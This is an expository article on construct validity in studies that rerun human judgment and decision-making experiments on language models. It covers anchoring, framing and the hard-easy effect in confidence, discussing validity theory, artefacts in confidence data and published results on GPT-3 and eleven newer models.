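# Construct validity when judgment and decision-making experiments are rerun on language models

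## From a human experiment to a claim about a language model

For more than half a century, psychologists have documented systematic errors in how people estimate quantities, choose between risks and judge their own knowledge. People are often overconfident, meaning that the confidence they report exceeds the share of their answers that are correct. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and shrinks, or turns into underconfidence, on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. When people consider an arbitrary number before estimating an unknown quantity, their estimates shift towards that number, an effect called anchoring. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same experiments to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many describe the results in the same terms, writing that a model "is overconfident" or "shows anchoring bias".

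Whether a psychological term used for people also applies to a model's score is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as an indicator of an unobserved psychological property. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of people, who arrive at answers differently from language models.

### How a language model answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities form the model's output distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for" in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again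 on the longer text, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

The probabilities come from training, which in current models has four stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely. The other three stages are called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people or another model preferred to an alternative. Finally, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and logic puzzles, trains the model to reason in several steps. A model trained to write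 out these steps before it answers is called a reasoning model. All of these stages can matter in a judgment experiment. For example, the web contains many accounts of famous psychology studies, and raters may well prefer answers that sound confident.

The prompt is the text a user sends. Developers usually place a system prompt before it to set the model's role and tone. Prompting does not change the model's weights, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, but only the context and the activity inside the network. If a researcher sends each question as a stateless call, in which the model receives only the text in that request, nothing carries over from one question to the next.

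Researchers can read the answer that the model writes in such a call or, where the developer allows it, look up token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the second method with a sentence about liking a film star, followed by a question about the sentence's sentiment. They compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". Researchers can compare "A" and "B" in the same way when the model chooses between two gambles. This gives the strength of a preference from a single call, whereas using written answers would take a hundred calls.

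### From paradigm to prompt

A paradigm is a standard experimental design with set materials, a manipulation and a scoring rule. In the anchoring task, the materials are a question about an unknown quantity, the manipulation is a high or low number shown before the question, and the scoring rule compares the resulting estimates. To rerun a paradigm on a model, a researcher writes the materials as a template with a gap for the manipulated part, fills the gap differently in each condition, sends each version to the model many times and extracts the answers from its responses.

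*CoBRA* (2025), a toolkit for adjusting biases in simulated social agents, adapts human experiments that were chosen deliberately. Its developers picked paradigms that were historically important, replicated well in people and were easy to turn into templates, and they used at least two for each bias. For framing effects, where people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, they used the "Asian disease" problem (lives saved against lives lost) and an investment and insurance version. These criteria are sensible, but they favor the experiments that psychologists have replicated and discussed most, which are also the most likely to appear in a language model's training text.

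Take an invented example. A researcher wants a model's estimate of the number of bridges in some city. The control prompt just asks for the number. The low-anchor prompt first asks whether the number is more or less than 20, the high-anchor prompt whether it is more or less than 120. After 200 stateless calls per prompt the mean estimates are 55 in the control condition, 48 after the low anchor and 73 after the high one. The bias score is the difference between a manipulated condition and the control condition, signed so that positive means the direction in which people err. Here it is +18 for the high anchor and +7 for the low one. (Many studies instead divide the gap between the high and low estimates by the gap between the anchors, which gives the anchoring index, 0.25 in this case.)

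The arithmetic is the same as for a human sample, but almost everything else is different. A participant in a laboratory answers once, remembering the instructions and having some idea of what the experimenter wants, whereas the 600 answers about bridges all come from one set of weights and three short texts.

### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychological experiments. GPT-3 was OpenAI's main model before ChatGPT and is far weaker than current models. They used its most powerful version, Davinci.

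The study began with twelve vignettes, short hypothetical scenarios from the literature, which GPT-3 answered at temperature 0. One was the Linda problem. After reading about an outspoken, politically active woman, people tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 gave the same wrong answer. On the cab problem, where people tend to neglect how common each colour of taxi is, its answer was approximately right. Wason's card task asks which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 named the correct two, which most people do not. On all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, it gave that wrong answer.

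Six of the twelve answers were correct, and Binz and Schulz could describe all twelve as human-like. However, they counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake, so a system that never made an error would also have had all twelve answers counted as human-like.

GPT-3 then stopped following the pattern when the problems were changed slightly. When the cards in Wason's task appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K instead of A, K, 4, 7, GPT-3 named A and K rather than A and 7. In the cab problem, 15% of the city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, but when asked how probable it was that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Binz and Schulz concluded that the vignette results were hard to interpret, both because small changes could alter the answers and because GPT-3's training data may have included the scenarios or similar ones, since many came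 from famous experiments.

Their remedy was to have a program generate the problems, in four tasks:

- In more than 13,000 choices between described gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance and somewhat worse than people.
- In a slot-machine task, where the value of each option has to be learned from its payouts, GPT-3 lost less than people did relative to the best possible choices (2.72 against 3.24 points). But it did not seek out the less-tried option when more rounds remained, as people do.
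- In a two-stage task about space travel, its choices fitted an agent that learns how its environment works, rather than one that simply repeats whatever paid off.
- In a causal reasoning task it gave the same predictions for two different causal structures, although the right answers differ.

The gambles also served as the test for biases. Binz and Schulz repeated the contrasts with which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had supported prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. Each contrast compares choices in two related problems. At temperature 1, with the order of the options balanced, they obtained the probability that GPT-3 would pick a given option in each problem and took the log-odds ratio as the bias score:

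log [ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂)) ]

If the option has a probability of 0.6 in one problem and 0.4 in the other, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, their ratio is 2.25, and the score is about 0.81. A score of zero means no difference between the problems, and a positive score means a shift in the same direction as in humans. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases tested: a framing effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, and extra weight on differences between small probabilities. It did not show the other three, which include the switch in attitude to risk between gains and losses.

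Binz and Schulz argue that generated problems cannot have been in the training data. This argument is persuasive for the exact wording of thousands of gambles, but weaker for the six bias contrasts, because the structure of those problem pairs and people's choices in them have been in print since 1979. The findings are also dated. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, an October 2026 study of seven models including Qwen3-Instruct, reports a framing effect in the opposite direction from the human one. The 2023 study therefore supports a claim about one model's outputs on particular problems. Claiming that GPT-3 had the same bias as people would require a theory of what that claim commits one to.

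### What a score is taken to indicate

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Some tests have an obvious criterion to check the scores against. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks can check whether the scores predict job performance, and skill with blocks need not matter in itself. A test of anxiety has no such criterion, because no single observation is enough to determine how anxious a person is.

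*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to decide what a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To decide, the researcher gathers results on which the two interpretations disagree. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, then ambition looks unlikely. The construct gets its meaning from this web of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and an interpretation of the test is supported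 when the scores fit those relations.

Overconfidence, like anxiety, has to be inferred from a measurement, even though its formula is simple. If a respondent's mean confidence exceeds their proportion of correct answers by 0.2, the gap could reflect a disposition to overrate their own knowledge. But the respondent might instead have misunderstood the confidence scale, or the questions might have been unusually deceptive.

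Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued in *Validity* (1987) and an influential 1989 handbook chapter that construct validity is the only kind of validity, and that all other evidence about a test contributes to it. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restated his view that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test, because scores depend on the respondents and the context as well as the items. Rerunning an experiment on a language model uses the same items with a different kind of respondent, so decades of validation on people do not transfer by default.

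Messick names two general threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or too broad and measure things unrelated to it. One of those unrelated things is familiarity with the material, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece. In ability testing, familiarity raises scores. In a bias paradigm, it could increase or decrease the measured bias, because a model trained on discussions of the Linda problem has been trained on both the correct answer and the famous wrong one.

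### Five sources of evidence

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the reference work for test developers in the United States. The country's main associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME) publish it jointly, and the 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence.

Evidence from content concerns whether the items cover the construct. A quiz on capital cities includes only a small share of the questions on which a person or a model might be overconfident, so a high overconfidence score on it could be specific to that topic.

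Response processes are what happens between question and answer. If anchoring means that a respondent starts from the given number and adjusts too little, then evidence of starting and adjusting supports interpreting the result as anchoring. Researchers can look for this evidence by asking human participants to think aloud, or by examining a model's written working or the network itself. Average answers alone are not enough to show the process. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) says of earlier anchoring studies that replicating the behaviour does not quantify how much each part of the prompt contributes to the probabilities of the possible answers.

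The internal structure of a test is the pattern of relations among its parts. If the disease problem and the investment problem both measure susceptibility to framing, a model that shifts strongly on one should shift on the other. A single score for "bias" in general requires a stronger assumption, that quite different paradigms measure the same thing. The results in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026) count against this assumption. gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, showed a framing effect under some conditions and no sunk-cost effect, and its anchoring depended on what it knew. An average of these results would not describe any of them. The results do not count against a score for anchoring alone, which needs agreement only among anchoring tasks.

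Relations to other variables are correlations like those in Cronbach and Meehl's example. A high overconfidence score on a quiz should go with forecasts that are too bold, and should not simply reflect the length of the answers. With people, researchers compute such correlations across hundreds of participants. A single model does not provide that variation, so researchers must correlate across models, versions or items instead, and the result means something slightly different in each case.

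The remaining consideration is the consequences of using the score. Suppose a hospital chooses a model to summarise referrals because it scored near zero on a test of anchoring. If the test used well-known textbook items, the model may still favour whatever diagnosis the referral letter mentions first. Any resulting harm would bear on the score's validity because it would stem from something the test failed to measure. Harm with another cause would be a reason to reconsider using the model, but not evidence about the score.

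### An attribute that exists and causes the score

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject the view that validity is a matter of accumulating evidence. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Denny Borsboom gives the full argument in a doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, maintaining that validity concerns what is true of a test, not what one finds out about it. On this view, validity does not come in degrees, and a network of correlations cannot stand in for the attribute, least of all in psychology, where the networks are so loose that Borsboom prefers the term "nomological sketchwork".

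Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer is one reply. People began with a crude sense of hot and cold, noticed that mercury expanded as things felt hotter, came to trust the mercury more than their skin, and only later had a theory of what temperature is. If they had waited for proof that temperature existed, they would have measured nothing. Borsboom can accept this history and still hold that the thermometer was valid before anyone could show it, because temperature was already causing the mercury to expand. The two sides disagree less about how to do research than about what researchers can conclude from many favourable correlations.

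With people, researchers can at least reasonably start by assuming that something in them corresponds to confidence in an answer. With a language model, researchers have to show this as part of their argument, as Lin (2027) stresses in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists. The word "variations" raises a further difficulty, because Borsboom allows that an attribute may explain differences between individuals without operating inside each of them in the same way. A researcher who tests one model must therefore say whether the model's state is supposed to vary from prompt to prompt, or whether some property is supposed to vary from model to model.

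### Four claims from one result

The bridge experiment gave mean estimates of 48, 55 and 73. A researcher might go on to assert any of the following:

1. The output shifts in this test.
2. The shift is stable across wordings, items and settings.
3. It reflects the same construct as in people.
4. The same kind of process produces it.

The 600 answers nearly establish claim 1. The researcher must still show that the gaps exceed the chance variation between calls, and must report the model version, date and temperature. Some of the +18 may come from the extra sentence rather than the number in it, because the control prompt omits the whole "more or less than" question. Comparing the high and low anchors avoids this problem, because those two prompts differ only in the number.

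Claim 2, stability, requires data on other quantities and wordings, which another 10,000 calls about the same city would not provide. Suppose the researcher adds forty other quantities and writes five parallel forms of each prompt, which are differently worded versions meant to measure the same thing. For 36 of the forty quantities, estimates move towards the anchor under all five wordings. But the shift disappears when the researcher states in the prompt that the number came from a wheel of fortune. The model therefore shows a stable tendency to follow numbers that might carry information.

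That detail matters a great deal for claim 3, because Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration used a wheel of fortune to show that even a plainly irrelevant number moved people's estimates. If a model's estimates don't shift in that condition, it is doing something else, perhaps something more sensible. If they do shift, the researcher can look for the rest of the human pattern, such as whether estimates move less when the respondent knows the subject. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports such a result for gpt-oss-120B, which anchored strongly when it had no knowledge to ground its estimate. This fits the human construct, but it also fits any reasonable estimator, which should rely on a hint more when it knows less. A rival explanation, which hardly arises with people, is that training text full of anchoring studies could have taught the model what answers follow such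 questions.

Claim 4 can fail even if claim 3 holds. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one both measure temperature, though they respond to it through different processes. Similarly, a person and a model might share a disposition to give too much weight to an irrelevant number but arrive at their estimates by unrelated steps. Matching averages or patterns across conditions cannot settle whether the steps correspond. The researcher needs a specific account of the human process, which psychologists still dispute in the case of anchoring, and evidence from inside the model that the anchor affects the answer through a corresponding process. Messick treats such evidence as one strand among several, so strong evidence of other kinds can make up for its absence. Borsboom and colleagues argue that validation research should study the processes that link attribute to score, so on their view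 a researcher who skips them has not properly tested claim 3 either.

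## The hard-easy effect and why any noisy confidence signal can produce it

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have argued over whether the hard-easy effect reveals anything about how people think. The argument matters for language models because several of the proposed explanations would apply equally well to any system that reports confidence, even a very simple one that doesn't think.

### The effect in people

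In the usual experiment, participants answer questions with two options, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and rate their confidence in each answer from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the hard-easy effect in 1977. They found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they did better. Later experiments reproduced the pattern so often that reviewers came to treat it as one of the two main findings about confidence, alongside overconfidence itself.

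Many psychologists attributed the hard-easy effect to a flaw in reasoning. Some proposed that people search their memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky suggested in 1992 that people respond to how strong the evidence looks and neglect how reliable it is.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, instead attribute the effect to how the questions are chosen. When people cannot recall an answer, they argue, they infer it from a cue. In West Germany in the late 1980s, when one of two large cities had a football team in the top division and the other did not, the city with the team was larger in 91% of cases. Someone who has learned this will be about 91% confident when using the cue, and will be right about 91% of the time if the pairs of cities are chosen at random. But quiz writers don't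 choose at random. They favor questions such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong. On a quiz full of such questions, people are still as confident as experience has taught them to be, but they get fewer answers right.

Eighty students at the University of Konstanz took both kinds of test. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, their mean confidence was 66.7% and they got 52.9% right. On 300 pairs made from 25 randomly drawn cities, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. Their estimates for the general-knowledge questions were off by only about one, even though they had been clearly overconfident on individual questions. For the city pairs, their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this difference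 between the two kinds of judgment, and the rival accounts had not.

Griffin and Tversky replied that the random pairs were also much easier (72% correct), so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the result. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) checked this across many studies. Mean confidence was 73% both in 95 samples of people answering selected questions and in 35 samples answering randomly drawn ones, but accuracy was 64% for the selected questions and 72% for the random ones. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was still 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. The choice of questions therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is similar. But the random samples also showed a hard-easy effect, though a somewhat weaker one, and that still needed an explanation.

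### Confidence that moves too little

Suppose that a respondent's average confidence follows this rule:

confidence = 0.35 + 0.5 × accuracy

On easy questions, where accuracy is 0.9, confidence is 0.80, so the respondent is underconfident by 0.10. On hard questions, where accuracy is 0.5, confidence is 0.60, which is overconfident by 0.10. Between the two sets, accuracy drops by 0.4 and confidence by only half as much. If difficulty is 1 − accuracy, then subtracting accuracy from both sides of the rule gives

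overconfidence = −0.15 + 0.5 × difficulty

If confidence rises with accuracy at slope b, overconfidence rises with difficulty at slope 1 − b, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A respondent who gives the same confidence every time has b = 0 and shows the largest effect of this kind, a slope of 1. The effect disappears only when b = 1, meaning that confidence rises as fast as accuracy.

Inattention can make confidence vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, but so can sound reasoning from a noisy signal. Suppose someone gets 70% of such questions right on average, and their sense of how hard a particular question is consists half of information and half of noise. They should then move only halfway from 70% towards the confidence that sense suggests. Their average confidence is 0.70 + 0.5 × (accuracy − 0.70), which is the rule above. They get 80% of the questions to which they assign 80% right,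 so their answers are well calibrated when sorted by stated confidence but still show the hard-easy effect when sorted by difficulty. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015) builds a fuller model on similar lines, in which limited ability to tell levels of difficulty apart helps produce a large hard-easy effect in people who otherwise update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

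Noise can also enter later, between a judgment and the number a person reports. Errors that are as likely to go up as down cancel out in an average, so they would not flatten the rule by themselves. But a confidence scale has ends, so someone who is certain can only err downwards, and someone who is guessing on a two-choice question can only err upwards from 50%. Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) had already reproduced the typical findings of both biases by adding random error to reports of perfectly calibrated judgments. Accuracy is lower than 95% among questions that received a report of 95%, because some reports landed there through an upward error. The average report is lower than 95% among questions with a true chance of 95%, because the errors had more room to go down. An analyst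 can therefore find either bias in the same data, depending on whether they group the questions by report or by true chance.

### The artefact of sorting on the score

In all the cases above, confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. The hard-easy effect can also appear without that weakness, if a researcher uses the same score both to define difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. Suppose a respondent has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always reports 75%. On 20-question quizzes, luck will sometimes produce 17 correct answers (85%) and sometimes 13 (65%). If the researcher calls the first quiz easy and the second hard, the respondent appears underconfident by 10 points on the first and overconfident by 10 points on the second, even though the quizzes were equally difficult.

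Researchers who study language models can easily make an extreme version of this mistake. If they run each question once and then label the ones the model missed as hard, they will find overconfidence on every hard question and none on the easy ones, however well calibrated the model is.

The fix is to estimate difficulty from one set of answers and overconfidence from another. Juslin and colleagues applied it to 17 of their own samples, where overconfidence before correction fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Splitting the questions reduced the figure to 0.42, and correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced it to 0.41. With both corrections it was 0.20 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They acknowledge that each correction relies on assumptions and that combining them could compound the errors. Even so, their estimate leaves little of the hard-easy effect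 to be explained by a flaw in reasoning.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, drew the most general conclusion. Over a series of tests, let r be the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence. Merkle proves that the hard-easy effect appears if and only if

r × SD(confidence) < SD(accuracy)

where SD is the standard deviation across tests. Dividing both sides by SD(accuracy) turns the left side into the slope b from the worked example, so the condition amounts to b < 1. It holds for a student who rushes through the experiment ticking confidence levels at random, since r is then zero. It also holds for a judge with perfectly calibrated confidence in every single answer, because luck makes the scores on finite tests vary more than the judge's confidence does. To see about everyone in between, Merkle modelled judges whose reports contain random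 error. On typical tests the effect would vanish only if the variance of that error exceeded roughly 0.15 to 0.2, and estimates from real participants are between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle concludes that the effect cannot help anyone choose between theories of how people arrive at their confidence.

The result for the perfect judge, however, depends on luck in the scores. If a researcher knew the exact probability that each answer was correct, a perfect judge would show no effect, and any remaining slope would have to come from confidence itself.

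### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the hard-easy effect in eleven models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, all of which now have successors. The researchers classed five as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six as chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). They set the temperature to 0, except for o3, which only runs at 1.

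The researchers measured stated confidence, the probability a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. This is one of several ways to measure a model's confidence. On five of the six question sets, they asked for brief reasoning, an answer, and the probability. On the sixth, HaluEval, they supplied an answer, told the model it was its own, and asked only how likely it was to be correct. About half of these supplied answers were deliberately false.

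Across all question sets, Michael and colleagues report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Those levels depend on how one pools the answers. Giving equal weight to every model and question set yields about 80% and 73%. The gap is 7 to 9 points either way, but it varies widely between question sets, as the averages over the eleven models show (differences taken before rounding):

| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
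|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science questions, four options | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | reading comprehension, four options | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles, five options | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| LifeEval | age at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
| HaluEval | confidence in a supplied answer | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Each row is based on hundreds or thousands of answers, so luck in the scores cannot explain much of this pattern. But the sets differ in far more than difficulty. In BoolQ, models gave a single number for their chosen answer, whereas in SciQ and SAT-EN they had to divide 100% among four options, which alone might have lowered their confidence.

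The effect is clearest in the results for the 86 logic puzzles, but averaging across all eleven models hides it. Four models (R1, o3 and both Geminis) solved about 96% of the puzzles, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% and had a mean confidence of 78%. Accuracy therefore differed by 59 points between the two groups, while confidence differed by only 16.

BoolQ fits the regression account less well. Juslin and colleagues proposed that overconfidence is good evidence of a bias at accuracies above 75%, where scale ends and sorting both push towards underconfidence. Ten of the eleven models were overconfident on BoolQ, nine of them with accuracies between 78% and 86%. A bias towards high confidence would explain this, but so would mistakes in the answer key, which lower measured accuracy without affecting confidence. The exception, o3, was underconfident by 9 points on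 an equal-weighted average of the six sets, so the finding that the models are overconfident as a group does not hold for one of the strongest.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, a new set of 808 questions, to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. The questions differ in the person's sex, the age already reached, and the permitted error, or radius, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

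The man in each question is hypothetical, so the researchers calculate the probability that a guess is right from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess k and a radius r, they take every age i from k − r to k + r, multiply the chance of surviving to age i by the chance of then dying at that age, and add up the results. With a guess of 80 and a radius of 1, the sum covers deaths at 79, 80 and 81, a small part of all deaths. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability for the best possible guess. Because difficulty is calculated from the tables and not from any model's answers, the sorting artefact cannot arise, and a perfectly calibrated model would get a slope of zero.

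At the 1-year radius, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, against an actual probability of 9.6%. At the 20-year radius it was 80.5% against 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is close to

confidence = 0.29 + 0.56 × actual probability

which is not far from the invented rule in the worked example. The actual probability rose by 82 points and confidence by 46.

For each model, Michael and colleagues also regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and one near 1 means it hardly changes. The coefficient averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The last column of the table below gives the share of answers in which a contamination check found strong evidence that the model was using values from the life tables.

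| Model | Class | Actual probability (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Hard-easy coefficient | Strong evidence of table values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.053 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.092 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.180 | 0.1 |
| o3 | reasoning | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.189 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 53.8 | 63.6 | 0.192 | 34.9 |
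| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.327 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.604 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.782 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.874 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 48.4 | 59.9 | 0.941 | 9.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.996 | 0.0 |

The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%, and all but the smallest Llama came within four points of that. So the models guessed about equally well and differed almost entirely in how confident they were. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the radius.

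The reasoning models' average confidence (53.5%) nearly matched their accuracy (54.2%). Their confidence was only slightly compressed towards the middle, like that of the sensible person in the worked example. The chat models' confidence was also compressed, but it was about 14 points too high overall, which sensible caution about difficulty cannot explain. Michael and colleagues mention one possible cause: post-training on human preferences rewards answers that sound sure. Such training might raise confidence overall without making it less responsive to difficulty, so the compression and the overconfidence may have different causes.

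In one respect, the compression is less excusable here than in a quiz. A quiz-taker has to judge whether a question is hard, but LifeEval prompts state the radius, so a model whose confidence barely changes between a radius of 1 year and one of 20 is failing to use information in the prompt.

### Token probabilities and contamination

Like people, the models seem to favor round numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence reports and 61.1% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. Because the models' confidence might be better than these written numbers suggest, Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen answer. They could do this only for GPT-4o and the two Llamas, and they left out HaluEval. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group,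 and averages the gaps. The two measures had similar errors, with stated confidence usually slightly better. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and fewer than 1% of them were multiples of 5%.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it might be, as Michael and colleagues recognise, because their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very probable whether or not C is right, so its probability mostly reflects agreement with the preceding sentence. The GPT-4o data were also incomplete because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, and the researchers entered zero for any option not among them.

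The life tables are public, so a model may have learned the numbers that define the right answer. To check for this contamination, Michael and colleagues first searched the written reasoning in 8,261 LifeEval answers for keywords that might be signs of it. The search flagged 75.6% of the answers, many of which mentioned life expectancy data only in general terms. They then had Claude Sonnet 4, also one of the eleven models, judge each answer. It found strong evidence of specific table values in 22.3%, weak evidence in 26.9% and none in 50.7%.

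Among the answers with no such evidence, the average coefficients were nearly the same as before, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. This is reassuring for the chat models, since GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 3 each kept more than 700 answers. It is very weak evidence for three of the reasoning models, because DeepSeek-R1 kept only 45 answers, o3 kept 36 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 35. The coefficient for o3 also more than doubled, from 0.189 to 0.412. The judge could see only what a model wrote, so it would have missed a model that used the tables without mentioning them.

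The four models with the most table values in their answers all have coefficients below 0.2. Learning the tables may partly explain their good calibration, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 did about as well with almost no sign of them. This affects what LifeEval measures, because a model that recalls the chance of dying at each age can add up the relevant chances and report the total as its confidence. That requires no judgment about the limits of its own knowledge, and the human experiments were meant to capture that judgment. Even a model that has not learned the tables is estimating how widely ages at death vary, whereas a quiz-taker who wonders whether Islamabad is bigger than Hyderabad is uncertain about a fact that somebody could look up.

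### What would point to a common cause

Michael and colleagues describe the regression account as the most parsimonious explanation of the human effect, and they explain their own results the same way. On this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. The data support this reading well. The researchers also write that the parallel between AI and human judgment "sheds light on its origins", but the pattern is not enough to support that claim, because very different processes can produce it. A coefficient of 0.7 shows that a model's stated confidence tracks difficulty too weakly. The same would be true of a weather forecaster who hedges towards the seasonal average or a program that prints "80%" after every answer.

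The study establishes that these models' outputs have the pattern (claim 1). Its evidence that the pattern is stable (claim 2) comes from several tasks, but with only one prompt template for each. To show that the models share the same construct or the same process (claims 3 and 4), a researcher would need results that differ depending on which possible cause is at work.

Researchers could easily improve the comparison by giving LifeEval to people. Michael and colleagues tested no human participants, so they compared their results with experiments that used different questions and scales. Researchers could also fit simple alternative rules, such as a constant answer or the halfway rule in the worked example, to both the human and the model data. If these rules describe both equally well, a shared psychological cause isn't needed to explain the results.

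Psychologists' theories about people suggest sharper tests. Griffin and Tversky's account can be tested with a coin known to land on one side 60% of the time. Four heads in 5 spins and ten heads in 17 spins are equally good evidence that the favoured side is heads, because heads lead by three in both cases, which makes the correct probability 77%. If people respond to how strong the evidence looks, they should be more confident after the 5 spins, where the proportion of heads is higher. A general tendency to give middling answers would not produce that difference. A model that showed a similar difference across many newly generated combinations would resemble people in a way that regression does not explain.

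In Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, calibration depends on how the questions were chosen. A model whose confidence depends on learned cues should be roughly calibrated on city pairs drawn at random, and overconfident on pairs chosen because the usual cues mislead. The hard-easy effect should disappear if the hard and easy sets are both random samples, and reverse if the hard set is random and the easier set consists of trick questions. Researchers could also ask a model how many of its last 50 answers were right, as the Konstanz students were asked, but they would have to include those answers in the prompt.

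*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam and added red herrings to some of them, which made those tasks close to trick questions. The red herrings hurt performance most on tasks the models had rated as easy. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks but otherwise barely tracked the models' own success rates. This again shows insensitivity to difficulty, with a different measure and a harder test than any in the LifeEval study. The results are also compatible with the idea that a model's sense of difficulty depends on cues that a well-placed detail can make worthless. To distinguish that idea from plain noise, researchers could test whether the same red herrings mislead economics students, and whether both students and models stay confident when misled.

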